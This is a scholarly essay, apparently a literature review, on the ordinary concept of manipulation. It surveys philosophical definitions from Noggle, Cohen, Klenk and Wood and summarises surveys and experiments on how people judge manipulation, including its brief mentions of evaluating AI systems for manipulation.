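# The ordinary concept of manipulation and how far a technical definition should depart from it

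## What is being asked, and why does the definition matter?

Manipulation is a way for one person to influence another. People usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and with coercion, which works by force or threats. Beyond that, they disagree about what it is. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the first philosophical papers on the meaning of the word to the 1970s. There were few others until the 2000s, when a debate began over "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards a better decision. Legislators now also want a definition so that they can prohibit manipulation, and AI researchers want one so that they can test for it.

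The philosopher Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) opens with an invented example. Tonya plans to do one thing, and Irving wants her to do another. He has given her his reasons without success, and he is unwilling to force her. Noggle lists ten other tactics Irving could try, and thinks each could reasonably be called manipulation. For example, Irving could charm Tonya until she wants to please him, or nag her until she gives in. He could make her feel guilty (a guilt trip), make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or let her see that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she sticks to her plan (emotional blackmail). He could also exaggerate the merits of his option, or dwell on the one aspect of her plan that frightens her.

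These tactics have little in common. Exaggeration gives Tonya false beliefs, while nagging can wear her down without changing her beliefs. Emotional blackmail works only if she notices it, whereas gaslighting probably has to go unnoticed. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) had already collected eight equally varied cases, including a swindler who poses as a police officer and the story that students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

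The list of tactics is also open to dispute. Noggle grants that not everyone will accept every item, and that some depend on details the story leaves out. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving does not manipulate her by making her feel guilty about it. If we had a well-supported theory, it might also give us reason to remove items. The examples are therefore evidence about what manipulation is, but a theory can sometimes justify rejecting them. A large part of the dispute is about how often it can do so.

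### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Of the concepts related to manipulation, coercion is the easiest to describe. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Someone who locks you in a room coerces you physically. A robber who says "your money or your life" doesn't physically restrain you, but makes handing over the money your only way to stay alive. A threat, in this sense, is a proposal to make you worse off if you refuse, unlike an offer, which would make you better off if you agree.

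Manipulation differs from coercion in more than the amount of pressure. Irving's warning that he will sulk looks like a threat too, and a common explanation for calling it manipulation is that it presses less hard. This view places influences on a scale, with rational persuasion at the bottom, coercion at the top and manipulation somewhere between. Cohen has a good counterexample. A gang member stops you in an alley and says he will beat you up unless you give him your shoes. In the same alley, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might well find the offer harder to resist than the threat, yet we call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

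Deception and manipulation overlap, but writers disagree about how much. Some manipulation involves no falsehood. In Cohen's example, a person who wants to jump the queue for a photocopier asks to go first "because I have to make some copies". This is true but is no reason to let them go first, since everyone in the queue has copies to make. Experiments nonetheless found that it worked about as well as a real reason. Cohen also describes a bad-tempered man, Smith, whom a stranger asks for directions to the market. Smith knows the way but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks this lie is not manipulation, because Smith took no interest in how the stranger's mind works and had no scheme for the stranger to serve.

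Noggle's 1996 analysis implies the opposite, because it holds that every lie is an attempt to lead someone away from true belief and is therefore manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, likewise treats deception as a special case of manipulation, so Smith's rude, three-second lie would count under its definition. Cohen's verdict seems closer to how people talk, since we would call Smith a liar but not a manipulator, though one philosopher's intuition about usage is weak evidence.

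Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is far too broad. Suppose someone dresses up for a job interview to make a good impression. One day's outfit gives the interviewer almost no rational basis for judging what the candidate is like on other days, so this is not rational persuasion. It isn't coercion either. The definition therefore counts it as manipulation, but hardly anyone would call it that; as Cohen remarks, we call it "dressing appropriately". Smiling at a clerk and patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder would also count. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that an engineer who had to build a system free of manipulation in this sense would face absurdly strict requirements.

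A defender could accept the result and say that the interview suit is harmless manipulation. Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this moves the problem without solving it, because we would then want to know what separates harmless manipulation from the other kind. That seems right, since anyone who wants to forbid manipulation or count instances of it needs that distinction, whether or not the word covers the harmless cases.

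Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" for something much more drastic. They imagine a neuroscientist or a supernatural being who programs all or most of a person's mental states, and they use the case to argue about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including our choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives the argument in three steps. First, a person manipulated into an act in this way is not free or responsible, even if she meets every condition set by those who think freedom is compatible with determinism. Second, a person whose act is merely determined does not differ from her in any way that matters. Therefore, nobody whose acts are determined acts freely.

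Noggle calls total reprogramming "global manipulation" to distinguish it from ordinary manipulation. Nothing Irving does to Tonya is that extreme. A guilt trip may take away a little of the freedom that total reprogramming takes away completely, but few writers have explored this possibility, and the definitions discussed here cover only ordinary manipulation.

### Klenk's question

A concept has a content, which is what the concept is about, and an extension, which is everything it applies to. In Klenk's example, the content of "bachelor" is something like "unmarried man", and its extension is all the unmarried men there are. A conception is a specification of a concept's content that someone constructs deliberately, for example for a theory or a statute. One poor conception of manipulation is "influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion".

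Philosophers have mostly tested such conceptions by what *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk 2022) describes as the method of cases. They take a real or invented case, work out whether the conception applies to it, and compare the answer with what they would have said anyway. The definition by elimination wrongly counts the interview suit as manipulation, so the suit is a false positive. A definition that required all manipulation to involve falsehood would wrongly exclude the photocopier queue, which would be a false negative.

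A definition of manipulation is harder to test than a definition of "bachelor", because people disagree more about which cases count. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first papers on manipulation, reported never having met anyone who did not know at once what sort of thing he had in mind. That holds for Iago, who talks Othello into murderous jealousy, but less well for Smith and the stranger. Jongepier and Klenk add that the intuitions used to test definitions may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western countries, in which case a definition could match them and still miss what most people mean.

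Klenk asks what manipulation is as a folk concept, the concept ordinary speakers use, and what it should be if we are prepared to depart from that concept for accuracy or for moral or practical reasons. An answer to the first question can be wrong because it describes a concept that already exists, while answering the second requires a decision and a standard for making it.

Klenk offers two criteria for an appropriate conception of manipulation. On the narrow criterion, a conception is appropriate if it captures all and only cases of manipulation, whether or not anybody can use it to write a law or design a product. The broad criterion considers both fit and the moral and practical effects of adopting the conception. It comes from recent work on conceptual engineering, the project of assessing concepts and changing the ones that serve us badly.

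The two criteria can conflict. Suppose a definition of manipulation leaves out nagging. By the narrow criterion that is a defect, and enough such defects are reason to reject the definition. A legislator who has no plans to outlaw nagging might not mind the omission, and might even prefer the definition because it is easier to apply in court. People who argue about definitions of manipulation without saying which criterion they are using can easily talk past each other. Klenk does not choose between the two, says it is unresolved how much weight broad considerations should carry, and doubts that anyone yet has a theory of how to choose a conception.

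### What changes with the definition

Klenk compares conceptions to searchlights, because each lights up some phenomena and leaves others in the dark. For example, Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal."

Suppose the designer of this assistant understands manipulation as hidden influence. She will check whether the user knows that the assistant has read the purchase history and that a machine wrote the message, and she may well fix the problem with a notice that explains both. But she would first have to decide exactly what must stay hidden for an influence to count as manipulation. If it is how the message was produced, then any unlabeled AI-generated influence is manipulative, however mild. If she instead understands manipulation as social pressure, she will look first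 at the shaming, which is in plain view. A notice would do nothing about it, so she would have to change what the assistant says.

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than if told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. A surgeon who knows this might use the first wording to get a patient to agree. The surgeon applies no pressure, so this is not manipulation under a definition that requires pressure. It probably is manipulation under a definition based on hidden influence, because the patient does not notice the effect of the wording. Which definition is right matters because medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent.

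Some defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to word the figure somehow, and that doing something unavoidable is not manipulation. Noggle answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job off the train as the doors close. The analogy shows that the surgeon can't be excused just because some wording is unavoidable, but we still need a definition to decide whether the surgeon manipulates.

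Current work on AI shows the same dependence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, and its remedy is an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in language model output. The interface makes sense if the problem is that people don't notice manipulation. It is likely to help less when someone recognizes the tactic and gives in anyway, as the target of a guilt trip can.

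### What counts, and what is wrong with it

Noggle separates two questions that we treat as one in everyday talk. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. A variation on the story shows that these questions differ. In it, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her emotions to find out where it is. Most of us would say that he manipulates her but is right to do so.

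The answers still constrain each other. An account of why manipulation is wrong presupposes some account of what it is, and two answers can be unacceptable together even if each has some appeal on its own. For example, the definition by elimination, combined with the claim that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, implies that rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anybody. Few people would accept that, so we must reject at least one of the two, though this argument doesn't show which.

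AI researchers have begun to adopt this division, but they don't always keep the two questions separate. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) first asks whether a language model's emotional influence is manipulation, then whether it is wrong. For the first question, it credits Noggle with the view that manipulation is covert influence. Noggle rejected that definition in 1996, because people can be quite aware that someone is tempting them or playing on their emotions and still give in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) combines the two questions when it raises the problem of how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* goes further and uses "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. Yet its definition doesn't mention harm, only influence that deliberately circumvents or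 degrades a person's capacity to reason, so it would include the interrogator who tricks Tonya into revealing where the bomb is.

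## What does the ordinary word "manipulation" cover, and does it always condemn?

Noggle distinguishes identifying manipulation from evaluating it, which assumes that we can do the first without the second. That depends on what the word means. If calling something manipulation already means calling it wrong, then the interrogator who plays on Tonya's emotions to find the bomb either acts wrongly or doesn't manipulate her. Philosophers have argued about this mostly from their own sense of how people use the word.

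### Handling things and handling people

The word comes from *manus*, the Latin for hand, and one of its two main senses is still "handling". An orthopaedist manipulates a fracture, a pilot manipulates a plane's controls, and a scientist manipulates a variable. None of these uses implies criticism. The other, newer sense is influencing someone's psychology. Cohen, using the Oxford English Dictionary, dates the first English record of the word in any sense to 1728 and the first record of the psychological sense to 1828.

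One word can express several concepts, so manipulating a person may be a different concept from manipulating a lever. Jongepier and Klenk give this reply to the argument that neutral uses, such as those involving the pilot and the scientist, show that the word is morally neutral. If the concepts do differ, those uses may be irrelevant. The reply seems right. "The doctor manipulated my wrist and then my husband" sounds like a joke because the verb has to change its meaning partway through the sentence.

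Neutral uses in which the target is a person are better evidence. Experimenters manipulate research subjects with the approval of an ethics board. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues have published studies of "manipulation" in which, as Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word means little more than "influence". But these uses come from a science that needed a general term. Someone who tells her husband "you're manipulating me" is saying more than that he has influenced her. Noggle accepts that a neutral definition may suit some scientific purposes, but thinks it misses part of what we typically mean in conversation, where we use the word partly to criticize an influence.

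### The case for a thick concept

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. If we call someone kind, we describe her as helpful and caring, and we also praise her for it. A person who could pick out kind people but did not know that kindness is good would not fully understand the concept. If manipulation is thick in the same way, understanding it involves understanding that it is bad.

Everyday complaints support this. In 1996 Noggle counted manipulation among the most common wrongs done to friends and loved ones, even by people who would never assault or steal from anyone. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, observes that "that's manipulative" is an extremely widespread complaint. People who make it seem to think it is criticism enough, without adding that the behaviour was also harmful or dishonest. Felicia Ackerman, whose work Jongepier and Klenk discuss, pointed to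 the features we associate with manipulation, several of which, such as deceptiveness and using others for one's own benefit, already look immoral.

The strongest version of the claim is that "manipulation" simply means "wrongful influence", much as "murder" means wrongful homicide, so "justified manipulation" is a contradiction in terms. A weaker version is only that the concept includes some negative evaluation, which other considerations can outweigh. On this version, the interrogator's manipulation of Tonya could be bad in one respect but still right overall.

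### Wood's two objections

The philosopher Allen Wood argued against moralised definitions in 2014. In one of his examples, a heckler interrupts a politician at a rally. The politician could have the guards throw the heckler out, but instead silences him by skilful manipulation, and we might well applaud.

The example is a serious problem for the strongest version, because if manipulation meant wrongful influence, we would be applauding a wrong. It is less of a problem for the weaker version. Perhaps we admire the politician's skill, or are relieved that nobody got dragged out of the hall, and we could have either reaction while still thinking the method was a little objectionable.

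Jongepier and Klenk add the case of an artist who sets out to produce a certain effect in us. This case is harder because the artist doesn't seem to do even a small wrong that would need outweighing. But people who call a film manipulative usually mean it as a criticism. Cohen himself cites a kitschy film that piles one tragedy on another to extort our tears. We seldom use the word for a film that makes us cry and deserves to. This suggests that our opinion of a film affects whether we call it manipulative, as we'd expect if the concept were thick.

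Wood also objects that if "manipulative" meant "influencing people wrongly", calling something manipulative could not explain why it is wrong. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it is manipulative" seems a reasonable and informative answer. Under this definition, though, we would only be saying that social media is wrong because it influences people wrongly. Wood concludes that moral argument would go better if we used words like "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation" for objective facts, which we could then give as reasons for condemning something.

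A defender of thickness can reply that thick terms explain well. "It was wrong because it was cruel" is a decent explanation, since you learn from it what kind of wrong to look for. Jongepier and Klenk grant that the descriptive part of a thick term would still be informative, but they think the explanation would lose some force because the negative evaluation would follow from the word's meaning. I think this loss is small. The person who asked about social media wanted to know which feature of it was objectionable, and they can learn that from the descriptive part of the answer.

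Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Wood's target is only the fully moralised definition, which most philosophers also reject. A term can carry a negative connotation without meaning "wrongful influence". For example, a definition could tie manipulation to deception or to bypassing a person's reasoning, both of which we have independent reasons to dislike. Calling social media manipulative would then still sound like a criticism, and it would explain what is wrong with social media, just as calling it deceptive does.

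Wood recommends that we use a non-moralised sense of the word, and this could be good advice even if most people now use a moralised one. Cohen quotes Wood to support his own procedure of looking for a purely descriptive concept first and considering a moralised one only if that fails. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but it gives us little evidence about the folk concept.

### Pro tanto wrong or presumptively wrong?

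Even if wrongness isn't part of the meaning of "manipulation", people might hear the word as a criticism because manipulation is usually wrong. "Gossip" works a bit like this. The phrase "harmless gossip" isn't contradictory, but few people would like to be known for gossiping.

"Usually wrong" can mean two things. Suppose Irving could find out where the bomb is just as quickly without manipulating Tonya. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, the fact that a method is manipulative always counts against it, even when something else matters more, so Irving should prefer the non-manipulative method. If manipulation is only presumptively (or "prima facie") wrong, we start by assuming that it is wrong, but the circumstances can cancel that assumption entirely. If they do so here, Irving has no moral reason to prefer the non-manipulative method.

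The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two views. On her view, the presumption that manipulation is wrong disappears in some settings, and manipulation there isn't wrong at all. Noggle suggests drama that plays on our emotions and misdirection in sport as examples. In all other settings manipulation is pro tanto wrong, though strong enough reasons can still justify it. Noggle thinks this may turn out to be the more plausible view. It fits the way we talk about the interrogator, whom most of us would excuse while wishing there had been another way. It also fits the way we talk about a footballer who sends a goalkeeper the wrong way, since we don't wish the footballer had done something else.

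Parmer defends a similar position, called "wrong by default", against the philosopher Sophie Gibert, who denies that an act is ever wrong simply because it is manipulation. Gibert offers cases in which manipulation seems entirely innocent. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, to get him to take bad risks. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters so that the sweaters will seem cheap by comparison. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity, and Gibert notes that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology.

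Parmer has a good answer to the last case. The police don't owe the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong by default. Parmer also doubts that the basketball player's tactics are as innocent as Gibert thinks. If they are permissible, that may be because the conventions of competition allow them for the sake of goods that the players share. This explanation is convincing for basketball but less so for the sweater sale, because it is less obvious that the shopper has joined a competition with the saleswoman.

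Parmer also argues that Gibert has to explain why so many people complain "that's manipulative" if manipulation as such is never the problem. Anyone who thinks the word is neutral has to explain this too.

### Does the concept have a definition at all?

The argument so far relies on the assumption that "manipulation" has some descriptive content for the evaluation to attach to. In 1995, Ackerman doubted that anyone could state that content as a definition, arguing that the word shows what the philosopher of language William Alston had called combinatorial vagueness.

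A term is combinatorially vague when many conditions bear on whether it applies and we can't say exactly which combinations are enough. "Tall" is vague in a more familiar way, along a single scale. There is no exact height at which people start to be tall, but we know that height is what matters. Ackerman's conditions for manipulation include deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses, inhibiting rational deliberation and being unethical. She held that none of them is necessary or sufficient.

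The last item on her list helps with the dispute about thickness. If being unethical is one reason we call an influence manipulation, but not a requirement, we should expect the word to sound like a criticism in most conversations but also to have some innocent uses. Each side in that dispute could then be citing real usage, but only part of it.

A concept like this can still be useful. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who points out that geologists study mountains even though nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for being one. But if no feature is common to all manipulation, no single feature can explain what is wrong with all of it.

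Another possibility is that the word has several overlapping uses, and that a definition can capture one of them. In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, the philosopher D'Ambrosio recalls presenting a definition of manipulation to audiences who called it "obviously wrong" and "ridiculous", and who had definitions of their own. He was unmoved, because he believed he had captured one central "strand" of usage. We would expect this reaction if different listeners had different strands in mind, but also if his definition was wrong.

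### Cohen's cluster account

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that the features on Ackerman's list belong together because they all make it natural to see one person as operating another like a machine. He calls this metaphor "mechanification" and thinks it is part of the concept of manipulation. It would explain how the word's psychological sense grew out of the sense of handling things, and why we say that manipulators push people's buttons or pull their strings. It would also explain what a guilt trip has in common with a clever lie, even though one works by pressure and the other by trickery.

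On this view, we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception. Most influence mixes argument with tone, timing and charm, and we find this unremarkable. If the mixture changes enough, we start to see the influence as manipulation. How much change that takes depends heavily on context. Cohen gives the example of someone who says, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on the relationship and how the person says it, this could be a fair reminder of what is at stake, manipulative pressure or an outright threat.

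Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, lists ten criteria that affect whether we see an influence as manipulation. None is necessary, and the more of them a case meets, the closer it is to a prototype, so manipulation is a cluster concept.

One of his own cases shows how the criteria work. A shrewd beggar follows a family until they go into a shop that sells expensive chocolates, and then asks the father for money. The father would not have stopped for him in the street a minute earlier, and he generally prefers to give to organisations. But his hand is now in his pocket, his children are watching, and he would be embarrassed to buy luxuries in front of a poor man, so he gives, as the beggar knew he would.

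| Criterion | The beggar and the father | Does it suggest manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | The beggar means to manoeuvre the father, not just to ask him | Yes |
| Intensity of intention | He has mastered a technique and waits for his moment | Yes |
| Getting into the target's head | He foresees what the father will think and feel | Yes |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | He uses the father's embarrassment | Yes, mildly |
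| Bypassing or subverting rational control | The father gives for reasons he accepts | No |
| Lack of transparency | The request is open, but the planning is hidden | Partly |
| Effect on the target | The father loses some money, in keeping with his values | Hardly |
| Acting for the influencer's own sake | The beggar wants the money for himself | Yes |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | There is a plan, but it ends with one donation | Partly |
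| Low expectation of influence in the setting | We expect such requests less in a shop than in the street | Yes, weakly |

Cohen is certain that the beggar manipulates the father, and most rows of the table support his judgment. But someone who cares most about rational control could read the same ten rows and conclude that the beggar merely picked a good moment to ask. The criteria have no fixed weights, and on Cohen's view perception determines which combinations qualify, so two people can agree about every row and still disagree about whether the beggar manipulates the father.

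This is a weakness if we want a theory to settle hard cases, but it may be a strength in a description of how people use the word, since people disagree about cases like this one. The account also predicts fairly well how our judgement would shift if the details changed. Few of us would call it manipulation if the beggar had been sitting in the shop doorway all day and asked everyone who came in, but most of us would readily call it that if he had borrowed a crying child for the occasion.

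### Is manipulation "not even typically bad"?

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, denies that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect, even if it is treating people like machines. He has claimed that it is "not even typically bad", and he thinks it seems bad because the most extreme examples are bad. In the abstract of his book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, he is a little more cautious, describing manipulation as often morally bad but not inherently so.

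Cohen makes the argument in two steps in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, written for a published debate with Noggle. First, manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because none of the features that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Second, manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, get past their inhibitions and understand one another where rational persuasion would fail or make matters worse. He argues that something so important to a good human life can't plausibly be bad in itself.

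The first step needs more than the absence of a common feature. Every poison is harmful, even though no single chemical is present in all of them. Similarly, every case of manipulation might be wrong in some respect, some because they deceive and others because they exploit. To rule this out, Cohen needs cases that are clearly manipulation and have nothing wrong with them. One of his candidates is using non-rational means to calm somebody's insecurities so that a social encounter goes smoothly. This seems harmless, but it is much less clear that people would call it manipulation.

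The same doubt arises about the list of everyday examples that opens Cohen's book, all of which he counts as manipulation. You set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to get yourself out of bed. You brush your teeth with toothpaste that contains an inert white pigment to make it look as if it will whiten them. You tell your small daughter that if she gets dressed faster than you, it will show she is truly a grown-up. You choose clothes to impress the people you are meeting at work, and you manage a big smile for your grouchy landlord on the stairs.

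Yet Cohen denies that dressing up for a job interview is normally manipulation, and it's hard to see why the clothes for the meeting belong on his list if the interview suit does not. He can say that such behaviour is manipulative under some descriptions and not under others, and that the forced smile is at most a mild case. But he also says that a good theory should fit common usage, and at least part of his list seems to go beyond it.

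This matters for the claim that manipulation is not typically bad, because "typically" could mean two things. If it means "in most instances", Cohen may be right, provided that the smiles and the toothpaste, which are very common, count as manipulation. But it could also mean "in representative cases", in the sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, however many penguins there are. On a cluster account, representative cases anchor the concept, and for manipulation these are cases like Iago's. If those cases are bad, we should expect the word to express condemnation.

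Cohen has an answer to the demand that Parmer puts to Gibert, which is that people complain about manipulation because they notice the extreme cases and overlook the mild ones. Another possible explanation is that people don't call the mild cases manipulation at all. Philosophers can't decide between these explanations by consulting their own intuitions, since Cohen and his critics have different intuitions about the mild cases. But they can ask other people what they would call the smile on the stairs.

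## What do surveys and experiments show about ordinary judgements?

When Klenk wrote his research agenda, he knew of only one group of studies that explicitly addressed the folk concept of manipulation. The psychologist Magda Osman ran them, most of them with Christos Bechlivanidis. Other researchers have studied the concept less directly, by asking how manipulative an app or a campaign seems, whether a speaker can call someone manipulative without criticising them, and how much blame a manipulated person deserves.

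### Manipulation outside awareness

Osman (2020), in *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, asked 399 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to describe a typical situation in which they thought someone had used psychological research on the unconscious "to manipulate behaviour". The instructions explained that the unconscious influences what we do without our being aware of how. Three coders sorted the answers. About 45 per cent of participants gave an example from marketing, sales or advertising. Another 18 per cent mentioned scientific or medical research, and 18 per cent gave examples, such as dating, casinos and police tactics, that fitted none of the main categories.

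Marketing may have come first simply because people associate it with manipulation. Osman notes that the public has linked advertising with unconscious manipulation since the 1950s, and 45 per cent of the 106 people who mentioned advertising brought up subliminal messages or something similar. The question also asked about applications of psychological research, and few people would think of Irving's guilt trip as applied psychology, even though it might be a good example of manipulation.

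In a second experiment, 198 people from the same four countries rated sixteen of these examples from 0 to 10. They rated how much the method influenced behaviour unconsciously, and how much the behaviour was freely chosen, followed from earlier intentions and was consciously controlled. A third experiment repeated this with 100 people in Britain. Osman expected people who saw more unconscious influence to see less freedom. There was no such relationship in the second experiment and only a weak one in the third. The gap between the ratings for unconscious influence and free choice varied more clearly with the type of situation.

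| Situation | Gap, 198 people | Gap, 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy (hypnotherapy) | +2.14 | +2.86 |
| Research (such as placebos, or messages played during sleep) | +1.76 | +2.35 |
| Media | 0.00 | +0.93 |
| Marketing | −0.43 | +0.31 (not significant) |
| Politics | −1.22 | −0.52 (not significant) |

A positive number means that people rated the unconscious influence higher than the free choice. They did so for hypnotherapy and research in both the original study and the repetition. The marketing result deserves little weight, because the paper describes it inconsistently and the repetition did not confirm it. The ratings fit two explanations. People may be right that hypnosis leaves them less control than an election poster does. Osman also suggests that they may insist on their own responsibility where it matters to them, as in voting and shopping, and give it up more easily to a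 professional.

These ratings can't help resolve the dispute about whether calling something "manipulation" always condemns it. Before the second experiment, the researchers removed every example in which a participant had openly said whether the influence was good or bad, leaving only neutral descriptions. That was reasonable in a study of free will, but it removed the evidence most useful for studying thick concepts.

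Osman and Bechlivanidis then surveyed 961 people of 46 nationalities, living in 27 countries, for *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*. This time participants described an experience of their own that they suspected was unconscious manipulation. Again 45 per cent chose an example from marketing. Research and the media accounted for 11 per cent each, politics for 3 per cent and therapy for 2 per cent. Participants also rated how aware they had been of the manipulation, how well it had worked, how much free choice they had kept and how much it worried them. They believed they had kept some free choice even if someone had manipulated them. Neither the setting nor a participant's country, age, gender, religion, politics or education reliably predicted most of the ratings.

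Osman and Bechlivanidis take this agreement as a sign of "near universally shared beliefs" about unconscious manipulation. The sample is very broad, but the question specified what kind of manipulation to consider, which may partly explain the agreement. People might agree about that kind and still disagree about whether nagging or flattery is manipulation.

The three studies in *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* show how much the framing of a question can matter. In the first, 222 people rated situations from a general point of view, and they suspected manipulation without awareness most in research and therapy. In the other two, 377 and 283 people considered situations they had experienced themselves, and media and marketing ranked highest. This is understandable, since most people encounter advertising far more often than research or therapy. We therefore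 can't find the typical case of manipulation just by asking people for one, because their answer depends on whether they are thinking about situations in general or their own experience.

### Do people think manipulation has to be hidden?

The hidden influence account holds that manipulation is influence that its target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. Participants in Osman's studies had no trouble finding examples of unconscious manipulation, but the researchers had asked for such examples, so their answers don't support the account's claim that all manipulation is hidden.

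Asking people to report their own unconscious manipulation is also puzzling, since they must at least have come to suspect it. The instructions to the 399 participants in the 2020 paper avoid a contradiction because they say only that we are unaware of *how* the influence works. A shopper can know that a supermarket wants her to buy more without knowing that the slow music is part of the plan. So even in these examples, the influence may not be hidden in the sense that a particular philosopher has in mind.

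Research on "dark patterns", website designs that steer users into things like unwanted subscriptions, gives some evidence about influence that people notice. Bongard-Blanchy, Doublet and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 people and found that they were generally aware that such designs could influence them, but that this awareness did not enable them to resist. *All in one stroke?* (2021), which draws on the same survey, reports that the nine designs tested differed in how easily people spotted them, how likely people thought they were to be influenced by them, and how acceptable people found them. General awareness did not correlate with how likely people thought they were to be influenced, though those who recognised more of the designs thought they were less likely to be influenced.

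The survey's title sentence makes sense, which is a difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. The survey doesn't test that view directly, though, because the researchers had classified the designs as manipulative before anyone answered. Awareness also comes in degrees. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) summarises earlier qualitative research in which users felt that something about a design was "off" but couldn't say exactly what made them feel manipulated. A defender of the hidden influence account could say that part of the influence was still hidden from these users, but that would be harder to say about a guilt trip whose target knows exactly what is going on.

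### Reasons and trusted sources

In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) asked people directly how manipulative they found an influence. Participants read short stories (vignettes) that differed only in the details being tested. In one story, a man sways you against voting to re-elect the mayor. He either gives you reasons or gives none, and he is either a close friend who shares your worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview you don't know. In the other story, an app gets you to eat more healthily, either by texting you reasons or by flashing subliminal images of healthy food. You either know or don't know that the health centre involved shares your aims.

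The analysis covered 403 Americans who each read one version of the voting story and 428 who each read one version of the eating story. They rated how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence was, each on a scale from 1 to 100. They rated it as less manipulative when it included reasons and when it came from a trusted source. The regression weights, which measure how strongly each detail shifted the ratings, were −9.1 for reasons and −7.7 for a trusted source in the voting story, and −11 and −8.9 in the eating story.

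The voting story is better evidence than the app story that offering reasons affects whether people judge an influence manipulative. The app that offers no reasons also works subliminally, so people who objected to it may have been reacting to the secrecy. In the voting story, the man who offers no reasons doesn't hide anything, yet people still found him more manipulative than the man who argued his case.

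The effect of trust is harder to fit into a definition based only on how an influence works, because the friend and the acquaintance do the same thing. Participants may have assumed that the friend had better motives, but people don't simply give the benefit of the doubt to anyone they know. In a follow-up, Niker and colleagues separated knowing someone well from sharing their worldview. A shared worldview clearly lowered ratings of manipulativeness (−6.3), while familiarity had a smaller effect that just missed statistical significance (−2.7).

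A study of crying, *The honesty behind tears*, also found that the setting changes how people judge the same behaviour. Participants rated the manipulativeness of people shown with or without tears, in situations designed to seem manipulative or not. Tears raised the average rating from 3.99 to 4.44 in the manipulative situations, but only from 3.40 to 3.58 in the others. This fits Cohen's claim that context plays a large part in whether we see an influence as manipulation.

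*Beyond Standard Defaults* (Ge and Jiang, 2026) reports three experiments on nudges in which reasons also made a difference. Participants imagined shopping online at a shop that had already selected an environmentally friendly product for them. In the "reason default" version, the shop explained its choice, for example by mentioning a lower carbon footprint, and told customers when a conventional product might suit them better. Participants inferred less manipulative intent from this version than from a plain default, and chose the green product more often.

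The explanation both gave a reason and openly acknowledged the alternative, and the comparison doesn't show which of these reassured people. The default that looked less suspicious also had more influence, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people judged manipulation by how strongly an influence affects choices. In other experiments on nudges, researchers have often asked whether people felt autonomous or saw a threat to their freedom, but someone could feel quite free while thinking that a shop was manipulating her.

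### A direct test of philosophers' criteria

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, Dekker (2024) showed 100 Dutch people an invented campaign that used social norms (information about what other people do or approve of) to change how they used energy. Some participants saw a campaign from the national government and others saw one from an energy supplier. Only some versions gave reasons for the campaign's goal. Participants answered questions about how manipulative they found the campaign and about four possible marks of manipulation drawn from the philosophical literature: bypassing rationality, covertness, trickery and indifference.

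Participants who thought that the campaign bypassed their reason, or that its makers did not care about giving them reasons, tended to find it manipulative. Perceived trickery and covertness did not significantly predict perceived manipulation, although participants often mentioned both when they described manipulation in their own words. Whether the campaign came from the government or the supplier made no difference to how manipulative participants found it.

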